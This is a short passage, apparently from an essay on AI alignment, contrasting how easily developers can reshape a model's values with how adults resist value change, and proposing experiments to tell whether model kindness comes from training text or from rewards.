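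Adults can resist attempts to change their values in ways that models can't. An adult's values are hard to change because she can refuse to listen, her friends expect her to stay the same, and she weighs new arguments against decades of experience. Developers can change a model's behavior in many areas with a few million tokens, and the model has no say. Good values are therefore easier to instill in a model than in a person, but also easier to remove. A model also can't be counted on to choose better company, as Megan Phelps-Roper did.

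The dispute between Byrnes and the shard theorists remains open. So far, developers have trained models on the writing of people with social drives and then rewarded them for results, so a model's kindness could come from the writing, the rewards or both. A fair test would give some models a reward that depends on another party's welfare, give otherwise identical models a reward for results alone, and compare how they treat that party after the reward stops. To test Carlsmith's proposal, researchers would have to ask models about cases as unsettled as the pigs once were, and find out whether people who had thought about those cases for a long time would endorse the answers.
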